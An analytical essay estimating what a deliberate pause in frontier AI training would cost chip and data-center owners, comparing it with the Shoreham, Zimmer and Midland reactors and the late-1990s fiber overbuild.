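# How far stranded-asset precedents apply to AI compute, and what a pause would cost

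## What it costs to halt a capital project, and what an AI pause would halt

An AI pause is a deliberate halt, by one company or by all of them, to making more capable artificial-intelligence models. Making these models requires data centers full of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI), along with cooling and power lines. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, five very large cloud and internet firms known as hyperscalers, spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that they will spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. A pause would remove some of the work that firms bought this equipment to do. Owners, lenders and customers lost heavily when earlier projects, including nuclear reactors and fiber-optic networks,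 stopped short, and many people expect the same of AI. Whether they are right depends first on what counts as a loss.

The question is now practical because leading developers have pledged to hold back under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development of a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, it must wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on rivals. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical"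 level of capability, a level its model Astra reached in September 2026. But OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported it.

### The owner's loss

An asset is stranded when it loses much of its value early because a rule, a market or a technology has changed. Every chip eventually falls behind newer ones, so the cost of a halt excludes losses that would have happened anyway. A chip's accounting life, the number of years over which its owner writes off the purchase price, can differ from its economic life, the number of years for which its output sells for more than the power and upkeep. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* lists the economic life of AI chips among the four assumptions that most affect the total cost of the build-out, with small shifts moving cumulative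 spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Suppose that a halt comes while the asset still has some economic life left. The owner's loss is then

L = V(continue) − V(halt)

V(continue) is the present value of the asset's future receipts minus its running costs if the work goes ahead. V(halt) is the present value of the same asset in the best use that the halt permits. If the halt is permanent, V(halt) is the salvage value, which is what the asset is worth in its best other use or on sale. If the halt is temporary, V(halt) also includes whatever the asset will earn once the original work resumes.

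A simple delay illustrates the formula. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center and estimated that opening it a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life cycle, or more than 5% of its total value. No machine is scrapped and no building is abandoned in that example, so the whole loss is the difference between the earnings from opening on time and the earnings from opening a year late.

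People often use one of three other sums instead of L, and each can be badly wrong. Suppose a firm bought a cluster of chips two years ago for $100 million and depreciates it evenly over five years, so its book value is now $60 million. If the firm keeps training models on it, the cluster will earn $80 million in present value. If a pause stops the training, the best remaining use is to rent the chips out, which will bring in $62 million over three years, worth $55 million today. L is therefore $80 million minus $55 million, or $25 million.

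The first wrong figure for the loss from halting is the $100 million already spent. That money is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover, so it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Halting a very profitable project can lose more than the project cost to build, because V(continue) may be far above the purchase price, while halting a cluster that was about to become obsolete loses almost nothing.

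The write-down in the accounts starts from the book value of $60 million, not the $80 million that the firm would have earned. Under American accounting rules, the owner adds up the undiscounted cash that the asset should still bring in, and writes the asset down to its market value only if that total is below the book value. Here the renting brings in $62 million, which is above the book value, so the accounts show no impairment even though the owner has lost $25 million. If the firm had chosen a longer accounting life, the book value would have been higher, and the same pause might have produced a large charge with no change in the real loss.

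Share prices are a poor measure of what a pause costs, because they also reflect products a firm has not yet built, rules it may or may not face, and anything else investors learn from the announcement. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. The delay is unlikely to have made Anthropic's chips more valuable. The same post announced other measures, including the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and security work and a proposal for legislation, and investors may have been responding to any of these or to something else. Share prices could also overstate the loss on existing assets. If an industry-wide pause made them collapse, much of the fall would reflect lower expectations of future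 growth, including growth from data centers that nobody had yet paid for.

### Why some assets keep their value and others don't

The size of V(halt) depends on what economists call asset specificity: how far an asset is worth more in one use than in any other. The classic treatment is by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, and their example is a printing press. A publisher pays the owner $5,500 a day for the use of the press. Running it costs $1,500 a day. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would fetch the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The owner therefore clears $4,000 a day with the publisher and $1,000 without, and the departure of the publisher costs $3,000 a day. Now add a second publisher who would pay up to $3,500. The owner can clear $2,000 a day from this second customer,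 and the loss falls to $2,000. The press itself has not changed. (Its purchase price, which works out at $4,000 a day, does not enter into either answer.)

Oliver Williamson, who built much of his theory of the firm on asset specificity, distinguished several sources of it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), three of which bear on data centers. An asset may be costly to move, as a building or a grid connection is. Its design may suit only one kind of task. Or it may be an ordinary asset built for one buyer, so that there is too much capacity if that buyer leaves. A single AI campus can have all three, in different parts and to different degrees.

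Evidence from plant closures suggests that specialized equipment sells at a large discount. In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro followed the equipment of American aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. It sold for far less than replacement cost, even after they allowed for its age, and the more specialized the equipment, the bigger the discount. Other aerospace firms were unusually common among the buyers. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had argued in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) that the firms best able to use a specialized asset are usually in the seller's industry, so when the whole industry is in difficulty, the best buyers are short of money or have no use for more equipment. Salvage value therefore depends partly on the state of the industry, and an owner who stops alone will usually recover more than one who stops when everybody else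 does.

Many firms that use data centers lease them, and a pause does not release a tenant from future rent unless the contract says so. The tenant's loss is the rent it has committed to pay minus what it can earn by subletting the space. A tenant with six years left at $100 million a year that sublets for $70 million a year loses $30 million a year, or $180 million before discounting. This assumes the capacity would have earned just enough to cover its rent. If the tenant expected a profit beyond that, it loses that profit too.

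A data center tenant usually owns the computing equipment, while the landlord provides the building and the energy infrastructure, according to a talk summary published by Princeton. A hyperscaler that paused training in a leased campus would therefore calculate its loss on the chips with the formula for L and its loss on the lease with the tenant's sum. The landlord would lose nothing while the rent was paid, so adding the landlord's lost use of the building to the tenant's wasted rent would count the same loss twice.

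### What an AI campus is made of

Specificity differs from one part of a campus to another, so the share of spending that goes to each part matters. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates are for a campus that is built to train AI models and draws 200 megawatts (MW), about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. He estimates that a one-gigawatt (GW) campus costs about $41 billion. The costs of the parts in the third column below are his 200 MW figures multiplied by five.

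| Part | 200 MW campus | 1 GW campus | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost of the facility at $11 million per MW. For the computing equipment, he assumed that about 70% of the capacity serves GPU-based training, at $40 million per MW, which gives the $5.6 billion (200 MW × 0.7 × $40 million per MW). That sum also covers networking, storage and control machines. In his slides for Columbia Business School, he attributes about 70% of it, or roughly $3.9 billion, to GPU servers. The September draft instead calculates the figure from about 1,170 racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at $4 million a rack, or about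 $4.7 billion in total. By either estimate, the accelerators and the servers around them account for about half of the cost of the whole campus, or somewhat more.

*Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives a lower total of $21 million to $31 million per MW including GPUs and servers, compared with Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 million. Its estimate for the shell, $8 million to $14 million per MW, roughly agrees with his, so almost all of the difference is in the computing equipment. It puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of the cost, compared with about a third in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. The power entry in the table covers substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection, but not power stations.

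### What each kind of pause would stop

Developers use this equipment for training and inference. Training makes or improves a model by running huge amounts of data or practice tasks through it and adjusting its internal settings. Inference is running a finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that training runs in long batches and does not need fast response times, so a training campus can be far from any city, wherever power is cheap and plentiful. He adds that firms tend to place inference closer to users because inference often has to produce answers immediately.

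Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, a model attempts tasks, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. Producing the attempts is inference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had to suspend some inference inside its own research clusters after a security incident in the summer of 2026. A rule against training would have to specify which inference it covers. The overlap is mildly good news for the owner of the chips, though, because some training equipment already does a form of inference.

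Proposals for a pause differ in what they would stop, and for costing purposes four kinds are enough.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What may continue | Best use left for a training chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-developer pause | One company's training of more capable models | Rivals' training; all inference | Inference, or rental to a rival |
| Industry-wide training pause | All developers' training of more capable models | Inference with existing models | Inference, alongside everyone else's idle chips |
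| Freeze on new capacity | The same, plus new large data centers or chip purchases | Inference in existing data centers | Inference, with no new chips arriving to compete |
| Full shutdown | Training and inference in large AI data centers | Computing that the ban does not reach | Sale, non-AI work or storage |

The only pauses so far have been brief ones by single developers. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. Anthropic has also postponed work for six weeks and may extend the delay. Both pauses were partial, and OpenAI kept up smaller-scale training throughout, so neither is much help in estimating what a company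 would lose if its training clusters sat idle.

Amodei (2026), the chief executive who ordered the second of these pauses, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers must slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He proposes, among other things, that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders called on the same day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards before each step up. Rules like these would amount to short, repeated, industry-wide training pauses if they stopped training during the wait. If they restricted only the use of a new model in research,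 the chips could continue with other work and L might be very small.

A freeze on new capacity affects unfinished projects, so the formula must also account for the money the owner has yet to spend, which a halt would save. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the owner of a one-gigawatt campus that has its buildings and power connection but no computing equipment has sunk $13 billion and still has $28 billion to pay. V(continue) is then the present value of the campus's future earnings minus that $28 billion. If the owner can cancel its chip orders without penalty, V(continue) is the most it can lose. If it can't, it must also pay for chips it is not allowed to install.

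## The case that AI compute would be stranded as reactors and fiber were

People who expect a pause to strand AI chips usually have one of two precedents in mind. American utilities spent billions of dollars in the 1970s and 1980s on nuclear reactors that never ran commercially, and telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber in the late 1990s than their customers could use. The fiber sat idle for lack of demand, while utilities abandoned the reactors because of some mixture of cost, regulation and weak demand. Neither precedent fits exactly, because a pause would stop AI training while people still wanted what it produces.

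### Shoreham

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed building the Shoreham nuclear plant on the north shore of Long Island for $65 million to $75 million. By 1973, when construction began, the design was larger and the estimate was $560 million. LILCO finished the main construction in 1983 and reported a final cost of $5.6 billion. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), $2 billion of that was interest, because LILCO had to keep borrowing through repeated delays. LILCO blamed changing federal safety rules for most of the increase. It also blamed Suffolk County, which had refused to help draw up an evacuation plan.

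In August 1985 LILCO began running the reactor at up to 5% of capacity, though it still had no full license. Its managers thought that a license was probable and that waiting would only add to the cost. The tests made the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive. The Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986, and that July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), whose tasks included closing the plant. In 1989 LILCO promised the state never to operate Shoreham and agreed to hand it over for $1, as Time reported. Federal regulators granted the full operating license in April 1989 anyway, so by then only a political agreement was keeping the plant shut.

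The state's utility regulator had already ruled that $1.4 billion of the cost resulted from management's mistakes. Shareholders absorbed that sum, less a tax deduction, and went five years without dividends, which LILCO valued at about $1 billion. The regulator spread the other $4.2 billion over 40 years of bills to ratepayers, the customers whose rates it can set to recover a utility's investments. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average LILCO bill, or $424 for a household and $3,735 for a business. The rate increases were part of a settlement meant to restore LILCO's credit rating, and many Long Islanders saw the settlement as a bailout.

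L, the loss from halting the plant, differs from all of these sums. The $5.6 billion was already a sunk cost by 1989. The settlement gave up the future value of the plant's electricity, minus fuel and upkeep, and left a closed plant with negative value. LILCO reported decommissioning, closure and property costs of $965 million. About $418 million of this was taxes and payments in place of taxes, much of which an operating plant would presumably have owed too. The remaining $550 million or so was for closing and maintaining the plant. Chip owners would have no comparable expense, since they can rent out, sell or store a halted chip without decontaminating it first.

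LIPA looked for another use for the site. A consultant found that LIPA could turn it into a 413 MW gas-fired power plant for a little over $215 million, saving ratepayers between $247 million and $799 million by 2013. LILCO replied that Long Island would need no more generating capacity until 2005 at the earliest, and that a new plant would be cheaper than a conversion. The State Energy Office agreed that the capacity wasn't needed yet, and LIPA put off the plan. A proposed ferry terminal was never built either. Demolition looked too expensive, because the Washington Public Power Supply System expected to spend more than $200 million demolishing its four reactors. In 1995 LIPA budgeted almost $69 million, which LILCO's customers would ultimately pay, just to keep the idle property.

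### Zimmer and Midland

Owners of two other halted reactors did find a second use for them. Three Ohio utilities formed a joint venture in 1969 to build the Zimmer nuclear plant near Cincinnati. In November 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped the work, partly because it could not be sure that the builders were keeping to their permit. According to *Electrical World*'s *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*, the plant was 97% complete and had cost $1.7 billion, but meeting the NRC's standards would cost another $1.8 billion. The owners chose instead to convert it to burn coal, which would cost $1.7 billion and give it a capacity of 1,300 MW rather than 800. That works out at $1.3 million of further spending per megawatt, against about $2.3 million for finishing the reactor.

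A feasibility study reported in *Nuke-to-coal switch nixed in Texas, still alive in Ohio* found that about 45% of the $1.7 billion spent on Zimmer was usable in a coal plant. A similar study for the South Texas Project, another nuclear plant, found that conversion would not pay. In 1985 Zimmer's owners agreed never to charge customers for $861 million of what they had spent, which left about half. The parties negotiated that figure without auditing individual parts, but the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Cincinnati v. Pub. Util. Comm* (1993) gives a rough check on it. The state regulator found that, after this and some later exclusions, the converted plant was valued at about what a coal plant on a new site would have cost. The remaining half had therefore paid for something the owners would otherwise have had to build. Zimmer entered service in March 1991, at a total cost of $3.069 billion.

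The owners' choice also shows where their loss came from. Once they had to meet the NRC's standards, they expected to do at least as well with coal as with the reactor, so abandoning the reactor at that point cost them nothing. They had already lost the money, through either the standards or the poor construction that left the plant so far short of them. An AI pause that ends when a developer meets a safety standard, such as the one Anthropic has committed itself to, would work similarly. The developer could pay to comply and accept the delay, or move its chips to other work for good, and would presumably choose whichever cost less.

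Midland, in Michigan, was a bigger failure. Consumers Power ordered the two-reactor plant in 1968 at an estimated cost of $349 million. When it canceled the project in July 1984, it had spent $4.2 billion and the plant was 85% complete. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Abate v. PSC* (1994) describes several problems. The builders had not compacted the soil properly, and one witness compared the cost of fixing this to paying for a third reactor. Federal inspectors found serious quality-control failures and ordered a partial halt in December 1982. Dow Chemical, the partner in the project, could leave without liability unless both reactors were running by the end of 1984, and it withdrew in July 1983. Consumers could no longer finance the work when it canceled the project.

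Consumers then put $1.5 billion of the abandoned plant, or 36% of what it had spent, into a partnership that turned Midland into a gas-fired plant supplying electricity and steam. Dow returned as a partner. The Oil & Gas Journal's *World's first nuclear to gas power plant conversion begins operating* reported in 1990 that the conversion cost about $650 million, and *Nuclear plant repowered as cogeneration facility* notes that this was less than a new gas plant of the same type would have cost.

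The 36% figure calls for some caution because the $1.5 billion was a book value. The partnership did pay a similar amount for the assets, giving cash, debt and shares worth $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *CMS Energy Corp. v. Attorney General* (1991). But the plant was worth that much partly because Consumers would buy its electricity and try to pass the cost on to ratepayers, so some of what the owners salvaged was going to come from their customers. A citizens' group predicted that bills would rise by 22% to 25%, while the company expected 10% to 15%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Midwest utility rising from A-plant mire*.

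The head of Consumers' parent company said in 1990 that about $20 billion of idle nuclear plant in the United States could be converted in the same way. He was selling conversions at the time, and his company had a contract to study one at Shoreham. On cost alone, though, Shoreham was a reasonable candidate. The consultant's estimate comes to about $0.52 million per megawatt, compared with about $0.47 million for Midland's conversion. The clearest difference was in the need for power. Forecasts showed that Long Island would not need more for another decade, while Zimmer's owners could show that they would need all 1,300 MW by 1991, and Consumers' customers had faced possible brownouts two summers running.

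These three plants are a small sample, but they suggest that the owner of a halted asset should ask whether it can physically do something else and whether anyone wants the result. AI chips clearly can do something else, because a chip that trains models can also run them. The case that a pause would strand them therefore depends on there being too little demand for running models.

### The fiber overbuild

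Fiber was stranded because its builders overestimated demand, not because a regulator stopped them. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), a post on an engineering society's blog that draws on press reports, puts American spending on fiber networks between 1998 and 2000 at more than $100 billion. Level 3, one of the new builders, was spending about $110 million a week. The industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at Bell Labs at the time, found that it doubled every year for most of the boom. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the rate the industry believed, compared with eightfold at the rate Odlyzko found.

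When investors saw the difference, Level 3's shares fell by 95%, and Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks went bankrupt. Prices for capacity on the busiest routes fell by more than half within a few years. Most analysts' estimates of the share of long-haul fiber carrying traffic were below 10%. The rest was dark fiber, meaning it had been laid but wasn't in use. The share of dark fiber overstates the waste. Most of the cost of a route is digging the trench and securing the right of way, so builders put in many more strands than they needed at first. Better equipment was also letting each strand carry far more traffic, which would have left strands dark even if demand had grown as forecast.

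Much of the fiber sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming and other new uses absorbed a large part of it in the early 2010s. By then many networks had been sold cheaply. Global Crossing listed about $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Less than two years later, Singapore's ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. In 2011 Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debts. The original investors lost nearly everything, but the cables remained in the ground for later owners to use.

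Fiber remained usable after sitting idle because it is durable. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives contrasts it with AI chips, whose useful life is perhaps five years. If a pause left chips idle for as long as the fiber was, they would no longer be worth buying when it ended.

### What stopped each project

The table compares these cases with AI chips in a pause. It gives the chips a service life of three to six years, based on the depreciation periods used by three specialist firms that rent out GPUs: Scaleway (three years), Nebius (four) and CoreWeave (six).

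| Case | Service life | Can it move? | Other uses | Who paid | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | Decades | No | Gas plant, studied and shelved | Shareholders $1.4 billion, ratepayers $4.2 billion | Cost, a dispute over evacuation, then an agreement with the state |
| Zimmer | Decades | No | Coal plant, reusing about half of the spending | Owners $861 million or more, ratepayers most of the rest | A federal order, then the cost of complying |
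| Midland | Decades | No | Gas plant, reusing about 36% of the spending | Ratepayers about $760 million, investors much of the rest | Bad construction, federal orders, a partner's exit and lack of money |
| Long-haul fiber | Decades | No | The original use, years later | Shareholders and lenders | Too little demand |
| AI chips in a pause | About three to six years | Yes | Inference, other computing, resale | Owners, their lenders and possibly customers | A company's choice or a rule, with demand still there |

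The last column matters most because whatever stops a project also affects what its owner can do next. When demand for an asset's product disappears, the asset loses its original use and most of its alternative uses. In 2002, a fiber company could not solve its problem by selling capacity to a different kind of customer, because every route already had too much. A rule against one activity still allows other uses. The NRC's order at Zimmer applied to a reactor, and people in Ohio still wanted electricity, which the owners could generate another way.

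Shoreham is the closest of the four to a pause in one respect, because the plant was ready and an agreement kept it out of service. But demand for new capacity was weak there too. None of the four was an industry-wide halt to something customers were eager to buy, so these precedents don't directly measure what such a halt would cost.

### Why the precedents might carry over anyway

Those who expect large losses argue that AI has the financial features that made the earlier halts so painful, on a larger scale. The spending is huge and runs ahead of revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American build-out would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. Over eight years, that would add up to about 29% of one year's GDP, compared with about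 1% for the $100 billion spent on fiber.

In 2025 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that the AI infrastructure bought in 2023 and 2024 would need about $800 billion of sales over its life to earn a good return. Morgan Stanley put sales of AI products in 2024 at about $45 billion. At that rate the equipment would have needed almost 18 years to bring in $800 billion, while analysts expected most of the chips to remain useful for three to five. Sales have grown quickly since then, but so has spending on infrastructure. The consulting firm Bain calculated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030.

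Debt also funds a growing part of the build-out. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that hyperscalers increasingly use leases, joint ventures and separately financed companies, so a project can carry a lot of debt even when the tenant's balance sheet looks safe. Repayment depends on continued demand for AI, how quickly the technology changes and the credit of a few tenants. Some lenders accept the chips themselves as collateral. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, warned in the Bloomberg column that debt secured on fast-depreciating chips was about to grow from tens of billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and that "there could be serious trouble". The column also reported that CoreWeave had $16.9 billion of net debt and was paying more in interest than it earned in operating income.

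The firms involved also depend on one another. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the leading chips, said it would invest up to $100 billion to help OpenAI build data centers full of its products. OpenAI had committed to paying Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year for computing, when its annual revenue was about $13 billion. If a pause made OpenAI unable to pay, Oracle would be left with buildings and chips it had acquired for one customer, and Nvidia would lose orders and part of its investment.

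Spending on this scale also gives some people strong reasons not to stop. Odlyzko said of the fiber boom that "there was a strong element of self interest" in the industry's optimism. Midland is better evidence, because the regulator held 300 days of hearings on it. In July 1980 Consumers' directors approved a schedule that their main contractor and their own reviewers had told them was unrealistic. The regulator concluded that the directors had been trying to keep Dow in the project, and it refused to let Consumers recover anything it spent after that date. LILCO similarly chose to test a reactor that it might never be allowed to run, which added decontamination costs to its losses.

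Investors, builders and chip suppliers could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company or a government that was considering a pause. That pressure makes a late halt more likely than an early one, and a late halt strands more assets because the owners keep building in the meantime. At Midland, four years passed between the decision that the regulator condemned and the cancellation. The pressure does not lower a chip's value once training stops.

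### A crash and a pause

Most writers who compare AI with fiber are predicting a market crash, not discussing a pause. The concern in the Bloomberg column is that a lack of demand, or a breakthrough that needs less computing, might force owners to sell chips en masse. The concern in the IEEE ComSoc post is whether AI will ever earn enough to cover its costs. Even if either concern proves justified, we would learn little about the cost of a deliberate pause, because a crash and a pause affect different parts of the formula for L.

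In the earlier example, a cluster was worth $80 million if training continued and $55 million if rented out, so a pause cost its owner $25 million. If there were no pause but demand for AI collapsed, and the cluster could earn only $20 million in any use, the owner would be $60 million worse off than it expected. A government ban on training would then cost the owner nothing more, because training would no longer be worth more than renting. A crash lowers both V(continue) and V(halt), while a pause leaves V(continue) high and costs the owner the difference between the two.

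So the losses on fiber don't directly show how much a pause would cost. They are too high if halted chips can be put to plenty of other uses, but they could also be too low, because fiber companies gave up a business that turned out to be worth very little, while AI developers might be giving up a very profitable one.

The comparison is stronger when it focuses on demand for future models. Firms are sizing their campuses, and borrowing to build them, in the expectation that better models will do more kinds of work and bring in far more revenue. An industry-wide training pause would prevent firms from developing those models. Claims that demand would persist through a pause usually mean only that customers would keep using existing models. A campus that needed the better models to cover its costs would be short of revenue much as fiber networks were short of traffic in 2001, even though a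 rule had caused the shortfall.

Debt makes this worse, because a borrower can default while every chip is in use. If the owner of the cluster in the example still owed $70 million on it, paying the lender all $62 million of rent would leave $8 million unpaid, before interest. The chips would keep working under a new owner, as Global Crossing's cables did. The lender's $8 million loss would be part of the fall in the cluster's value, not an addition to it.

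How closely a pause would resemble the fiber crash therefore depends on how much of the planned capacity could be funded by revenue from today's models. It also depends on what is paused. If every developer stopped training but construction went on, new chips would keep arriving with no better models to run on them, which is the situation the fiber companies were in. A freeze on new capacity would hurt builders and chip makers more than a training pause alone would, but it would protect the owners of existing chips from some of the competition that ruined the fiber companies.

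## The case for a cheaper pause and the case for a costlier one

AI chips differ from reactors and fiber cables in four ways that matter for a pause: they lose their value within a few years, they can do other work, their owners can't recover losses from regulated customers, and a handful of very rich companies own a large share of them. People who expect a pause to be cheap and people who expect it to be costly mostly agree on these differences, but disagree about whether each one raises or lowers the cost.

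Few of these writers were discussing a pause. Vladimir Nesov, who made much of the case for a cheaper pause in online comments about AI, was considering a slowdown in AI spending, in one instance after a market crash. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT who has repeatedly contrasted chips with fiber, is warning about a bubble. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blog post by the investor Peter McCluskey, does consider a deliberate pause, in which an international agency limits AI development for two years from 2028. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical paper on how fast to develop AI, also considers one. Most of what the other writers say about the chips themselves also applies to a pause.

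### Short life

A chip cluster commits its owner for a few years, compared with decades for a new reactor. On the cheaper reading, stopping chips near the end of their lives forfeits little, because they have already earned most of what they ever will, and the owner can skip the next purchase. The Bloomberg column on Advisor Perspectives notes that hyperscalers facing weak demand could "cut back on capex [capital spending] and sweat existing assets". They could do the same in a pause. Nesov made a similar point about developers, which can cut spending on training and research at short notice.

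He also argued that sites outlast the chips inside them. Owners replace chips every few years, so at some point they can install each new generation in a building that housed an old one, without new construction or a new grid connection. He estimated that a few years after a slowdown, the same annual spending would support about twice as much computing.

Kedrosky draws the opposite conclusion from the same short chip life. "These are not railroads," he wrote in a July 2025 piece quoted by Willison (2025). In an interview with Krugman (2025), *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, he compared a data center full of GPUs to "a warehouse full of bananas". He expects an AI bust to leave burned-out chips, whereas the telecom bust left usable fiber. He also rejects the argument about refitting. Chips are 60% to 70% of the cost, he says, so the owner would still face most of the bill even if the power, cooling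 and concrete were free.

Investors in railroads, power stations and fiber lost money, but the public used what they had built for decades. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, doubts that AI chips will bring the public a similar benefit, because it is hard to use three-year-old chips to compete with companies that run the latest ones.

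Kedrosky's objection to refitting applies less to a pause than to a bubble. A company that planned to keep training would have had to buy the next generation of chips anyway, so that purchase appears in both V(continue) and V(halt) and cancels out when the loss is calculated. The pause uses up only the working life of the chips already installed.

Idle chips can still cost their owners a lot. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) puts the cost of capital at 87% of the cost of inference. The owner bears this cost whether or not the chips are busy, and "a GPU-hour not sold is gone". Unlike fiber, a chip with four good years left loses half of them if it sits idle for two. The current stock of chips is also too new for the case for a cheaper pause to hold as stated. The hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to double in 2026, so much of their equipment is nearly new.

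The cost of a pause also depends on why chips have short lives. Kedrosky told Krugman that heat is a bigger cause than obsolescence. Training runs a chip flat out, which he likened to entering a car in two 24-hour races, while inference is more like driving it to church on Sundays. If he is right, his own argument supports the case for a cheaper pause, because chips would wear out more slowly if they were idle or moved to lighter work. Idle chips would still become obsolete as newer models arrived. The evidence on wear is mixed. Kedrosky put the mean time between failures at about two and a half years, but David Bader, a professor of data science, told Duffy in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* that about 9% of GPUs fail each year. At that rate, about three quarters would still work after three years, and obsolescence would be the main problem unless the pause also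 stopped sales of new chips.

Skipping the next purchase is also harder than it sounds. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud providers and owes much of it regardless of how much capacity it uses, an arrangement called a take-or-pay contract. Nesov recognized that cloud companies lose money when developers cut back, because inference data centers need years of use to pay for themselves. A take-or-pay contract shifts that loss back to the developer, but in either case the chips have already been ordered.

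A temporary pause may still set developers back by less than its full length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a lab whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. The lab resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped, so it passes later milestones faster than it otherwise would have. On the paper's formula, if computing power doubled every year, a one-year pause in which the lab learned nothing would delay a milestone originally three years away by only about two months. But this requires somebody to keep buying chips during the pause, which is the spending that those who argue for a cheaper pause hope to avoid. Some people also see the catching up as a danger. The paper cites warnings from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a stock of unused computing power could make AI advance very fast once a pause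 ended.

### Other work for the chips

Shoreham never found a second use. The owner of a training cluster can often switch to inference without changing the machines.

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar states this case fairly before arguing against it. A few developers do most of the training, while businesses throughout the economy use inference. Chips can therefore pass from training to inference and later to general scientific computing, finding new users at each step. Nvidia gives roughly this answer to people who doubt how long its chips stay useful. Bader's estimates are consistent with this argument. He told Duffy that a GPU is good for 18 to 24 months of training and then around five more years of less demanding work such as inference.

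McCluskey's Bayesian Investor post applies the idea to an actual pause. It assumes that spending on training would fall by 90%, and that the resulting drop in the price of computing would attract more inference and make up some of the difference. Nesov thought that cheap computing might leave AI developers about as well off as before, with the cloud companies taking the loss. Because lower rents save money for those who rent chips, the owners' losses would overstate the cost to the whole economy. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, are similarly hopeful about a market-driven slowdown, which they expect to turn developers' attention to useful applications.

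Kshirsagar replies that the buyers and sellers of used chips are "substantially the same people". A used chip is useful only to a firm with power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and firms that have all these tend to own too many chips already. This argument applies Shleifer and Vishny's point about specialized assets to chips. New generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months and push down the price of older ones, much as Tesla's price cuts on new cars reduced the value of used Teslas by 25% to 30% a year. Where electricity is scarce, an owner may do better to scrap a working chip and use its power for a newer one. Kshirsagar cites the fall in rental prices as support.

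He is writing about the ordinary turnover of chips in a growing industry, not about a pause. In a pause, an owner with its own inference customers wouldn't have to sell its chips, so the shortage of buyers would mainly hurt owners without them, such as a GPU cloud whose one big tenant has stopped training. But an industry-wide training pause would also free every developer's training chips at once, which normal turnover never does.

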